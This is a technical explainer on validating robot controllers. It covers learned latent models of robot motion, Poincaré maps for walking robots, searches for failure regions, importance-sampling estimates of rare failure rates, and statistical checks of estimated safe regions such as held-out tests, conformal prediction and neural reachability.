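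More latent dimensions don't help when the sensors miss the relevant variable. In a simulation from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a wheeled robot crosses a hot plate, but the robot looks burnt in colour images only after it has left the plate. A filter with both colour and infrared images made the robot accelerate off the plate before it overheated. A filter with only colour images did not predict far enough ahead. Similarly, a video on the *V-MORALS* (2026) project page shows two pendulum runs that start in the same latent region because their positions are similar, but end in different regions.

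A latent map could support a guarantee about the robot if the engineer knew a number γ with

‖E(φ(x)) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ for every state x in the working range.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to transfer Lyapunov functions from the latent space to the robot. The prediction error then acts like a bounded disturbance. For example, suppose a latent function V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, each step of g reduces V by at least 10%, and γ = 0.01. Then V eventually settles at or below 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

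If the same condition held, the engineer could correct the Morse graph by enlarging every ball by γ, as with the learned switching model. The enlarged balls would give an outer approximation of the encoded robot's motion within the valid cells.

But γ has to bound g's error at every state, and it can be large when different states share a latent point. If two states share a point and their encoded results are 1 apart, g must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A ball of radius 0.5 covers about a fifth of the latent square, which would probably merge the attractors. Without a formula for the robot, the engineer can only estimate γ from trials.

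Even a perfect latent prediction doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Lutkus and colleagues show that when the latent space is smaller than the state space, the latent state can converge to the goal's latent point while the robot's state stays away from the goal. To avoid a similar error with safety limits, they count a latent point as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it.

*V-MORALS* weakens the guarantee further by including in a region of attraction every cell with some path to the attractor. The rigorous definition of Vieira and colleagues requires every path from the cell to end there. In the four-cell example with f(x) = 1.5·arctan(x), the cell [−1, 0] has a path through [0, 1] to the attractor at 1.451, so the weaker rule gives that attractor the region [−1, 2]. But every state in this region below 0 converges to −1.451, so a third of the region is wrong even though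 the arrows are correct.

Aladin and colleagues write that their regions divide the space into distinct basins and give a formal guarantee. But regions under the weaker rule can overlap, so either the guarantee doesn't hold or their software applies a stricter rule than the paper describes. Even with a stricter rule, the guarantee would fail because the method labels an attractor by majority when both successful and failed trials end there, so a "success" attractor may contain failures.

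The result is still a predictor of success and failure, and it may be a good one, but the engineer can measure how often it is wrong only by running the full robot from starting states that were not used in training.

### Sampling the motion once per step

A walking robot never comes to rest, so its goal is a repeating cycle. Impacts also make a time-τ map discontinuous. For example, suppose a ball hits a paddle at 5 m/s and leaves at 5 m/s in the opposite direction. If two such balls start almost together, one may have hit the paddle by time τ while the other has not, so their velocities differ by 10 m/s. As with the toggle switch, no Lipschitz constant can bound this jump.

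A Poincaré map avoids both problems by sampling the motion at the same event in each cycle. For a walking robot, it takes the state just before one foot strike to the state just before the next. If Δ gives the state just after an impact, and T is the time from then until the next impact, the map is

f(x) = the state reached from Δ(x) after time T.

T varies with the starting state, whereas τ is fixed. If the robot falls and never takes another step, f is undefined for that state.

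Suppose the ball comes down at speed v, and the paddle sends it back up at 0.8v + 1 m/s. The ball returns at the speed it left the paddle, so the Poincaré map is f(v) = 0.8v + 1. The map describes the ball by one number instead of its height and velocity, and the repeating bounce is a rest point of the map at 5 m/s. A ball that first hits the paddle at 4 m/s comes down at 4.2 m/s the next time and at 4.89 m/s after ten bounces. Each bounce removes a fifth of the remaining difference from 5 m/s, so the cycle is an attractor.

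Whenever the motion between impacts and the impact map are both smooth, and no impact leads immediately to another, the repeating cycle attracts nearby trajectories exactly when the rest point of f does. A map of f's basins therefore also shows which foot strikes lead the robot to settle into its gait. But a humanoid's state at a foot strike still has far too many dimensions to cover with a grid.

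### A humanoid's steps in 12 numbers

*HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, L4DC conference, June 2026) combines a Poincaré map with an autoencoder. Its largest test is a simulation of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with a walking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The encoder compresses the 59 numbers that describe the robot just before a foot strike to 12, and another network predicts those 12 numbers at the next strike. Training used 108,403 simulated eight-step walks, far more than anyone could collect on hardware.

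The encoder must keep every direction in which errors grow or last, but it can leave out directions in which they decay quickly and still predict the long-term motion. Suppose that in a linear system, an error in one direction shrinks to 90% of its size with each step, and an error in another direction shrinks to 10%. After three steps, 73% of the first error remains but only 0.1% of the second, so a reduced model can leave out the second direction.

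Werner and colleagues then compute a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearised step map and look for its largest valid level set. They check validity by sampling rather than with a verifier, so the region is an estimate even for the learned map. To test the region on the full simulation, they draw 2,000 latent points from it, decode them into complete robot states and run the controller from each one.

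The robot stayed up in about 99.9% of these runs. If two of the 2,000 runs failed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The robot stayed up in only 75.6% of runs that started from a grid of points filling a cube around the region. A run counted as a success if the robot's height never dropped below a threshold during a 150-step simulation, so the test measured whether the robot fell, not whether it settled into its gait.

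The region also covers very little of the cube, since an ellipsoid inside a 12-dimensional cube can fill at most 0.03% of it. About three quarters of the cube's grid points were stable, so the region probably contains less than a thousandth of the stable latent states. This cautious estimate is more useful than a large region with many false positives, but it gives little information about where the controller starts to fail.

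All 2,000 test states also came from the decoder, so they lie on a surface of at most 12 dimensions within a much larger state space. A push or a stumble could easily take the robot off that surface. Werner and colleagues prove that stability carries over from the latent space to the robot if the robot stays on the surface and the encoder and decoder are perfect there. They assume, without proof, that the robot returns quickly to the surface from nearby states. A large error in a direction that the model leaves out might make the robot fall before the error decays.

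The paper's hardware result compares the model's prediction with nine steps of a real G1. This tests whether the latent model can follow a normal walk, but not the region of attraction, which would require starting or pushing the robot near the region's edge.

### Joining the states before and after an impact

A Poincaré map leaves out what happens between steps, and it needs a way to detect impacts. *CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) keeps the motion continuous in time instead. It trains an encoder to send the states just before and just after an impact to almost the same latent point. The ball arriving at 5 m/s is then close to the ball leaving at 5 m/s in the latent space, so the trajectory passes through the impact without a jump. The method doesn't need labelled impacts, because it identifies them from unusually large changes between consecutive measurements.

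Joining states in this way requires extra dimensions. If we glue each edge of a flat square to the opposite edge, we get a torus, which needs three dimensions. If we twist one pair of edges first, we get a Klein bottle, which needs four to avoid passing through itself. A smooth surface of n dimensions always fits into 2n dimensions. CHyLL therefore has more latent variables than state variables, whereas MORALS and HALO have fewer.

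Teng and colleagues tested CHyLL's long predictions on four small systems. For the simplest ones, they used 800 simulated trajectories for training and 200 for testing. On a bouncing ball, CHyLL's mean squared error was 0.271, compared with 0.332 for a Neural ODE, a standard network for continuous motion. In the Neural ODE's predictions, the ball also sank visibly into the ground. Without the training term that joins the states, CHyLL's error rose to 0.371.

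The most robot-like test was a simulated walker with two legs and a torso, whose state has six numbers. CHyLL's error was 0.234, compared with 0.275 for the Neural ODE and 0.253 for a version with a latent space. The latent version's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 over five training runs, so CHyLL's advantage over it is uncertain. In another simulation, a controller used the learned model to juggle a ball with a paddle. Its average cost was 5.2, compared with 259 with the Neural ODE and 4.4 with a Koopman model, which makes the dynamics linear in a learned space.

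These tests measure how well the model predicts trajectories. Teng and colleagues do not compute a region of attraction or test a complete robot. An engineer could in principle build a Morse graph in CHyLL's latent space, where a Lipschitz constant would again be meaningful, even at impacts. But for the six-variable walker, the 2n rule gives 12 latent dimensions, and a grid with only ten divisions per axis would have a trillion cells. Keeping only the cells near real data would remove most of them, but nobody has shown that the remainder would be manageable.

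## Searching for failure regions with few trials

When Werner and colleagues tested the region they had estimated for their walking humanoid, about one run in a thousand ended in a fall. Random trials from such a region nearly all succeed, so they provide little information about where the failures are. An engineer can learn more from the same number of trials by using earlier results to choose the next start, though the best choice depends on the goal.

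A single failure refutes the claim that the robot succeeds from every start in a region, so an engineer looking for one can ignore most of the region. Tracing the boundary of the failure region requires trials on both sides of it. Estimating how often the robot will fail in use requires knowing how likely each trial's conditions are in use and how likely the engineer's sampling was to produce them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one.

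### Halving the interval around the boundary

The capped pendulum, released at rest, recovers from 25 degrees and falls from 40, so the boundary lies between those angles. A trial at 32.5 degrees fails, which narrows the interval to 7.5 degrees, and a trial at 28.75 degrees then succeeds, which narrows it to 3.75. Each trial halves the interval, so k trials shrink it by a factor of 2^k. Ten trials locate the boundary to within 0.015 degrees, while evenly spaced trials would need about 1,000 for the same precision.

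On hardware, halving the interval stops being useful sooner, after about seven trials if the engineer can set the angle only to within 0.1 degrees. A fixed time limit also blurs the boundary between success and failure, because a pendulum released near that boundary moves away from it slowly.

With two state variables the boundary is a curve, and the engineer has to repeat the bisection along many lines. For a precision of 1/64 of each axis, 64 lines with six trials each take 384 trials, compared with 4,096 for a full grid. With four state variables, bisection takes 1.6 million trials and the grid 16.8 million. Bisection needs about 11 times fewer trials in both cases, but each further state variable multiplies the number of trials by 64. It also finds only one crossing per line, so it can miss a pocket of failures between two successes.

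### Sampling where the outcome is least certain

Neighbouring lines usually cross the boundary at similar places, and level-set estimation with a Gaussian process can use that similarity to save trials. It needs a number g(x) that measures by how much the trial from state x succeeded or failed. For a speed limit, g could be the limit minus the highest speed in the run, so negative values are failures and the boundary is where g = 0.

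After a few trials, the fitted model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for g at every state. The engineer classifies a state as a success if μ − κs is above zero and as a failure if μ + κs is below zero, where κ sets the level of confidence. All other states stay undecided. *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019) relaxes both conditions by a small tolerance, so the procedure can also classify states very close to the boundary.

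A natural rule is to run the next trial at the state where the probabilities of success and failure are closest to equal. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that this rule can get stuck. Suppose one state has a predicted margin of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of success is 54% at the first state and 69% at the second, so the rule picks the first, even though its margin is already known to within about 0.02.

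The straddle rule avoids this by choosing the state with the largest value of

κs(x) − |μ(x)|.

With κ = 2, the two states score 0.019 and 1.5, so the next trial goes to the second. The rule favours states that are both near the predicted boundary and poorly known. The engineer runs the trial, refits the model and evaluates the rule again, usually on a dense grid of candidate states. The refinement loop of Vieira and colleagues instead picks random points in the estimated region.

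The straddle rule can still place too few trials in a part of the region where the model is wrongly confident. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws a fixed share of its trials uniformly from the whole region and uses the straddle rule for the rest.

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that the approach requires g to be at least continuous. A margin to a safety limit over a short run often is, but the pendulum's final angle jumps at the separatrix. Dietrich and colleagues fit their model directly to outcomes recorded as 0 or 1 and look for where it crosses 0.5. This works with any black box, but each trial carries less information because the outcome doesn't show how narrow a success was.

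### Finding one failure

Falsification treats the search for a failure as an optimisation problem. The engineer minimises the margin g over all permitted starts and disturbances, and stops when g falls below zero. For example, a cross-entropy search draws a batch of starts, keeps the 10% with the smallest margins, fits a normal distribution to them and draws the next batch from that distribution. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists other solvers researchers have used, including genetic algorithms, tree search, surrogate models and reinforcement learning.

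Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because the first failure a search finds may be too improbable to matter. Lee (2018), *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the simulator as a game in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance at every time step. The agent is trained to maximise the probability of the whole trajectory, subject to the trajectory ending in failure.

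Suppose that random pushes on a pendulum follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 at each step, and that the pendulum falls once the pushes add up to 4. Compared with no push, a push of size a lowers the log-probability by a²/2. One push of 4 therefore lowers it by 8, while four pushes of 1 lower it by 2 in total, so the four small pushes are about 400 times as likely. A search for the largest possible disturbance would miss this more likely failure.

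Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. They find a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the agent's reward. Lee's framework also has a version that looks for failures of one system that another system avoids, which is useful for checking whether a new controller is worse than the old one.

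### Estimating a small failure probability

If a robot fails with probability r, the relative standard error of an estimate from N random trials is

√((1 − r)/(rN)).

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million trials, about 100 of which would be failures. If each trial is five seconds on a pendulum, that takes 58 days of continuous motion. Simulation is often too slow as well. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), plain sampling took 2 billion samples and 520 days of computing for a simulated lander that fails about six times in ten million.

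Importance sampling draws more trials from the conditions where failures are likely and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability density of condition x in use, and q(x) the density from which the engineer samples, called the proposal. Each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of w(x) over the trials that failed.

If the engineer samples a condition 100 times more often than p would, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The ideal proposal is p restricted to the failure region. It would give the exact failure probability from one trial, but to use it the engineer would already need to know the region and its probability.

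Even a rough proposal can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose all the failures lie in a part of the range where the robot starts 1% of the time, and 1 in 100 trials started there fails. If the engineer samples only from that part, each failure has a weight of 0.01, and estimating the overall failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 9,900 trials instead of a million.

If only half the failures lie in that part, the estimate settles at 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. More trials only make the estimate look more precise, and nothing in the results shows the error.

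A common precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws some trials from the ordinary distribution p. If a tenth of 10,000 trials come from p, those trials have only about a 5% chance of including one of the missed failures. If they do include one, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The mixture makes the estimate correct on average, but most engineers who ran this test would still report half the true rate.

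### A pendulum that can fall two ways

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, observed this error in experiments. One of their systems is a simulated pendulum under random torque disturbances, which fails if it tilts more than 45 degrees to either side within 20 time steps. About 2 in 100,000 runs fail. They compared plain sampling with three learned proposals. The cross-entropy proposal uses the same distribution of disturbances at every state, while the other two adapt the disturbances to the current state. One of these is trained by reinforcement learning, and the other, their own method SPAIS, fits a neural network to sampled trajectories that fail or nearly fail. The table gives the average absolute error as a share of the true failure probability, over ten repetitions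 of 50,000 samples each.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy proposal | Reinforcement learning proposal | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

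The cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Across ten repetitions, its estimates were consistently too low, by 54% on average with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Plain sampling estimates varied far more, because 50,000 runs contain about one failure on average. Plain sampling would need roughly nine million runs to match the 6% error of SPAIS. The true gain from SPAIS over plain sampling may be somewhat different, because the reference value comes from ten million plain samples with about 200 failures and is uncertain by about 7%.

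An estimate also needs a confidence limit, and the binomial bounds for ordinary trials do not apply to weighted ones. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. With a defensive mixture that draws a share α of the trials from the suspected failure region, W is 1/(1 − α).

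The weighted bound is tighter than the binomial one only when the search finds failures and they have small weights. With α = 0.5 and 299 trials without a failure, the weighted bound on the failure rate is 5.8% at 95% confidence, compared with 1% for ordinary random trials. In a simulated car-braking problem, where the failures lie in a thin strip, the weighted bound approached the true rate much faster than the binomial one. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million samples gave bounds of 0.0138 with weighting and 0.0143 without, while the true rate was about 0.0137. Weighting helped little here because the Gaussian process had located the quadrotor's failures inaccurately.

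*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) saves more trials by fitting a model to a small number of real ones and doing the importance sampling on the model, where each sample takes very little computation. The weights correct for how the samples were chosen but not for errors in the model, so the estimate leaves out any failure region that is missing from the model.

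### Failures of learned manipulation policies

Several recent search methods look for failures in policies that handle objects. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. Its algorithm moves a few points on the object's surface, simulates the policy on each new shape, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and varies those further.

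The search cut a grasping policy's success rate on 22 household objects by 76% on average, relative to the original shapes. Random changes to the same surface points cut it by 65%, so an optimiser was not needed for much of the drop.

The team then printed some of the shapes and tested them on real arms. A plug-insertion policy succeeded in 90% of trials with the original plug, and in 22.5% and 55% with two altered plugs, at 40 trials per shape. The simulator had predicted 25% and 45% for the altered plugs. In 20 grasping trials per altered object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. These results strongly confirm that the failures found in simulation also occur on real arms. Retraining in simulation on each altered plug raised the real success rates to 90% and 82.5%, respectively.

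In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict a policy's failure rate from edited photographs of the scene, without simulating the robot. They use an image generator to change the lighting, for example, or add a person. They then measure how far the policy's internal response to each edited image is from its responses to familiar images. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images whose distance exceeds a threshold.

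The team checked the predictions for two policies under twelve conditions in more than 500 hardware trials. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each measured rate comes from about 21 trials and has a standard error of up to 11 points, so sampling noise may explain much of the 10-point difference. The method correctly predicted that raising the table a few centimetres would lower success rates far more than having a person stand nearby. The higher table reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

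*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) searches for unsafe behaviour in six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The method places a hazardous or fragile object where the robot's arm usually passes, runs the model, and moves the object toward the arm's path until the arm hits or grasps it. In the LIBERO simulator, the search triggered the chosen unsafe behaviour within ten adjustments of the object's position in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the model. The weakest model had the lowest rate, probably because it often failed to carry out the steps that lead to the hazard, so a low rate does not always mean that a model is safe.

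### Failures in walking and driving

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a learned walking controller for the four-legged Go2 robot fails on bumpy ground in simulation. A neural network trained on earlier runs scores the risk of 10,000 possible bumps, and the riskier ones are sampled more often. About 120,000 weighted runs gave an estimated failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000. Those runs contained at least 681 failures, whereas the same number of runs with plain sampling would have produced about 43. Retraining on risky terrain, while keeping the original controller for easier ground, reduced the estimated failure rate to 1.5 in 10,000.

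He and colleagues also used weighted trials on a real arm that picks up a banana. From 50 trials per policy, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%) after the same kind of retraining. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, was only 12.4. For estimating an ordinary average, the 50 trials were about as precise as 12 unweighted ones. A proposal distribution that targets failures well can estimate the failure rate more precisely than this number suggests, but the result is still imprecise, as they acknowledge.

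*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. The planner uses rules and optimisation rather than a learned policy, but the search treats it as a black box. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise distorts the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The table compares plain sampling with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model trained to generate dangerous noise.

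| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing produced many more collisions, but they followed a single pattern and were far less likely under the noise model. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, about as likely as ordinary noise. Of its nine collisions, the team classed four as physically unavoidable and five as planner failures. An engineer would learn more from those five than from another 2,000 uneventful runs. However, the noise represents the worst that the truck's specification allows, not measurements from a real sensor, and no road test checked the results.

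### Biased trials and empty searches

Only the first collision rate in that table estimates how often the truck would crash under the noise model. Trials that an engineer chose because they looked likely to fail are not a random sample, so their raw failure count depends as much on how the engineer searched as on the robot.

The bias can also make a controller look better than it is. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested a scripted pick-and-place controller in simulation, first in 10,000 conditions spread evenly over the range and then in 10,000 near the estimated boundary between success and failure. The success rate was 33.3% in the first set and 63.9% in the second, because most of the range is in the failure region, far from the boundary. Pooling the two sets gives 48.6%, which overstates the controller's success rate over the whole range by almost half, though the pooled data are useful for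 training a model of risk, as Kim does. The simplest correct estimate uses only the first 10,000 trials. Using all 20,000 requires weighting each trial, which in turn requires a record of the probability with which the sampler chose it.

Once the search is over, an engineer who runs new trials at a fixed condition doesn't need the weights. For example, the 40 insertion trials that Goel and colleagues ran with each printed plug are an ordinary sample for that plug, but they don't measure how often such a plug would occur.

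A search that finds no failure proves little by itself, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum or the failures may require conditions the search did not cover. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), attacks that combined small changes to commands, sensor readings and outside forces made learned walking controllers fail where attacks of a single kind had not.

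A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the engineer can argue that it covered the region. With a trustworthy Lipschitz constant, each successful trial also rules out failure at nearby states, so enough trials could cover every state. Otherwise the engineer can reserve some trials for random sampling, as Dietrich and colleagues do to keep their search from getting stuck. If 100 of 500 trials are drawn uniformly from the region and none of those 100 fails, the failing share of the region is below about 3% at 95% confidence. The other 400 trials may be much more likely to find a failure, but they cannot tighten that limit unless they are weighted.

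## Checking the map with fresh trials

A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces every trial in its training data exactly, even if its predictions between those trials are badly wrong. The lunar lander's map could therefore agree with all its training trials and still wrongly place up to 22% of the working range in the region of attraction. The same problem arises whenever engineers redraw a region to exclude each failure they find. The final region contains no known failures, however many unknown ones remain.

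Only trials that were not used to draw the region can test it. They usually have to run longer than the one-second trials used to make the map, because those often end before the pendulum reaches the upright position.

### Freezing the region

The engineer first fixes the region, the controller, the success criterion and the time limit, then draws starting states inside the region from a stated distribution, usually a uniform one. Because the region rarely has a simple shape, it is easiest to draw from the whole working range and keep the states that fall inside the region. Every trial runs to the time limit unless it fails sooner, and each failure counts as a false positive.

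If the controller succeeds from all 299 fresh starting points, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails from less than 1% of the region. This limit does not depend on a kernel, Lipschitz constant or outer approximation, so it holds even if the assumptions behind the map are wrong.

A much smaller test can expose a poor map. The first Gaussian process map of the pendulum wrongly included an area about a twentieth the size of the true region. If the controller fails from 5% of the mapped region, 59 trials from random starting points in that region have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

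After a failure, the engineer can report the weaker limit that the Clopper-Pearson formula gives. They can't cut the failing start out of the region and count the other 298 trials as a test with no failures, because the new outline depends on the test results. They can use the failure to improve the map, but the improved region needs new trials.

### Testing several candidates

An engineer may have ten candidate regions, perhaps from ten kernels or confidence levels, and want to report the largest one that passes. With the Bonferroni correction, a total risk of 5% allows 0.5% for each test, so each test needs ln(0.005)/ln(0.99) trials, or 528 after rounding up. Testing all ten separately would take 5,280 trials. It is usually better to choose one candidate using the old data and test only that one, which takes 299 new trials.

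The order of testing also matters. If the engineer starts with the smallest region, moves outward and stops at the first failed test, 299 fresh trials per region are enough without a correction. A false claim can then occur only if the first region that is too risky passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. Starting with a large region and shrinking it until it passes requires a correction, because each oversized region tested has a chance of passing.

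Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, shrink regions this way for a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables in total. Their algorithm simulates 158 starts drawn from a ball of states. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and draws a new batch. They claim with 99.9% confidence that the final ball has a failure rate of at most 10%, but leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

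A simple calculation largely closes that gap for a single search. The number 158 comes from a general formula that is very cautious here. A ball with a failure rate above 10% passes a batch of 158 with a probability below 6 in 100 million, so the total risk stays under 0.1% even after 10,000 rounds of shrinking.

### Using trials to set the size of the region

Conformal prediction uses fresh trials to correct a prediction. Suppose the map predicts a safety margin for each start, such as how far a cart will stay from the end of its track. The engineer runs n calibration trials and scores each one by how much the map overestimated the margin. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number

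⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. The corrected region contains the starts with a predicted margin above q. With 59 trials and ε = 5%, q is the 57th score. If that score is 3 cm, the engineer keeps only the starts for which the map predicts more than 3 cm of spare track.

This works because the score of a new start, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The new score therefore has at least a 95% probability of being at most q. When it is, the true margin is at least the predicted margin minus q, and that difference is positive everywhere in the corrected region.

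That 95% is an average over calibration sets. A set of unusually easy trials gives a threshold that is too low. With 59 trials, about 43% of calibration sets give a threshold that covers less than 95% of new starts. An engineer who wants a guarantee for their particular threshold can use the largest of the 59 scores instead of the 57th smallest, which covers at least 95% of new starts with 95% confidence.

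The scenario approach chooses the region by solving an optimisation problem in which every trial is a constraint. For example, the engineer can look for the largest level set of a learned function that contains no failed trial. Only one number, the level, is adjusted, so this takes as many trials as a held-out test, even though the same trials also choose the level. Regions with more adjustable numbers require more trials. The smallest ellipse around a set of end states in the plane has five, two for its centre and three for its size and shape. The engineer can also discard some constraints, which gives a larger region but a weaker guarantee.

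| Method | What the trials decide | What the guarantee covers | Fewest trials for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | nothing | the region in hand, at 95% confidence | 59 |
| Conformal, usual rank | one threshold | an average over calibration sets | 19 |
| Conformal, largest score | one threshold | the threshold in hand, at 95% confidence | 59 |
| Scenario, one number | one threshold | the solution in hand, at 95% confidence | 59 |
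| Scenario, ellipse in the plane | five numbers | the solution in hand, at 95% confidence | 181 |

When conformal prediction or the scenario approach shrinks a region, the 5% failure limit applies to starts drawn from the original region. At most 5% of those starts both lie in the smaller region and fail. If only a fifth of the starts lie in the smaller region, up to 25% of that fifth could fail. To get a 5% limit for the smaller region itself, the engineer has to stop changing the region and draw new starts inside it.

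Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the methods on the task of enclosing the possible end states of a chaotic oscillator. With 1,500 test trials and a one-in-a-billion risk that the bound fails, the held-out test gave an average upper bound of 2.26% on the share of missed end states. Conformal prediction gave 2.80%, because it had to allow for every possible number of misses.

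In another comparison, with 1,047 trials and a 5% target, an already accurate ellipse had an area of about 19.5. Conformal prediction reduced that area by 3.2, while the scenario approach reduced it by 0.2. A smaller set is less safe here because it misses more end states. Dietrich and colleagues recommend held-out testing for a tight limit with few assumptions, and the scenario approach for building and certifying a set in one step. They consider conformal prediction most useful for repairing a poor prediction.

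### Neural reachable sets

Researchers have tested regions on a large scale in reachability analysis, which studies the states a system can reach within a time limit. In the version most relevant to safety, a value function gives the smallest margin to failure along the trajectory from each state, assuming the best control. States with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, where no controller can prevent a failure. The remaining states are safe under the best controller. The value function solves a partial differential equation, but solving that equation on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five or six state variables. DeepReach (2021) instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. The network also supplies a controller, which steers toward higher values.

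Errors in the network can make a failing state look safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check the predicted safe region by drawing random states from it and simulating the learned controller. One of their systems has nine state variables and consists of three cars that must avoid each other. A region with no failures in about 3.7 million samples covered 56% of the state space, with a guaranteed safety level of 99.999%. Allowing some failures raised the coverage to 81% and lowered the safety level to 99.974%. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, which gives the same safety level of 99.974%.

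Dietrich and colleagues point out a mistake in the conformal derivation of this result. Conformal prediction requires an error rate fixed in advance, but Lin and Bansal set theirs from the number of failures they observed. Lin and Bansal's formula is still valid as a held-out test of a fixed region. They also compared many regions, but they allowed a risk of only 10⁻¹⁶ for each, so even a million candidates would bring the total risk to at most 10⁻¹⁰.

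If too little of a region passes the check, improving the network can make more of it pass. Lin and Bansal retrain their network on the outcomes of simulated runs. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) guide training with trajectories from a separate optimiser. The table gives the share of the state space that passed the check with each network.

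| System | State variables | Required safety | Original DeepReach | Improved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 99.99% | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 99.99% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 99.99% | 0% | 19% |
| Drone moving vertically | 2, plus a control gain | 99.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Small racing car | 7 | 99.9% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
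| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 97.1% |

In three cases, the original network predicted a safe region, but none of it passed. For the vertical drone, a grid solution shows that the true safe share is 26.2%, so the improved network's region left out only 1.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the true share for the larger systems, so the volume left out is also unknown.

These checks use far more trials than can be run on hardware. Showing that a controller is at least 99.9% safe, with a 10⁻¹⁶ risk of error, takes 36,823 trials without a failure, about 12 times as many as at 95% confidence.

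A probability limit also doesn't bound how far a missed state may lie from the estimated set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain new samples with the promised probability and still be far from the full reachable set. Some researchers aim for guarantees that don't depend on sampling. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) computes a formal bound on the network's error, and *ConDR* (2026) constructs the solution so that the estimated tube contains the entire true tube. Like the Lyapunov verifiers, these methods need equations for the dynamics.

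### What a simulated test says about the real robot

A test in simulation puts an upper limit on the failing share in the simulator. This gives a limit for the real robot only if the engineer also knows how much the two failing shares can differ. If they differ by at most half a percentage point, for example, a limit of 0.1% in simulation becomes 0.6% on the robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a limit on the difference between simulated and real dynamics at each state, with a stated confidence. But it relies on a Lipschitz constant and dense samples of the state space, and these requirements also make it hard to map the robot directly.

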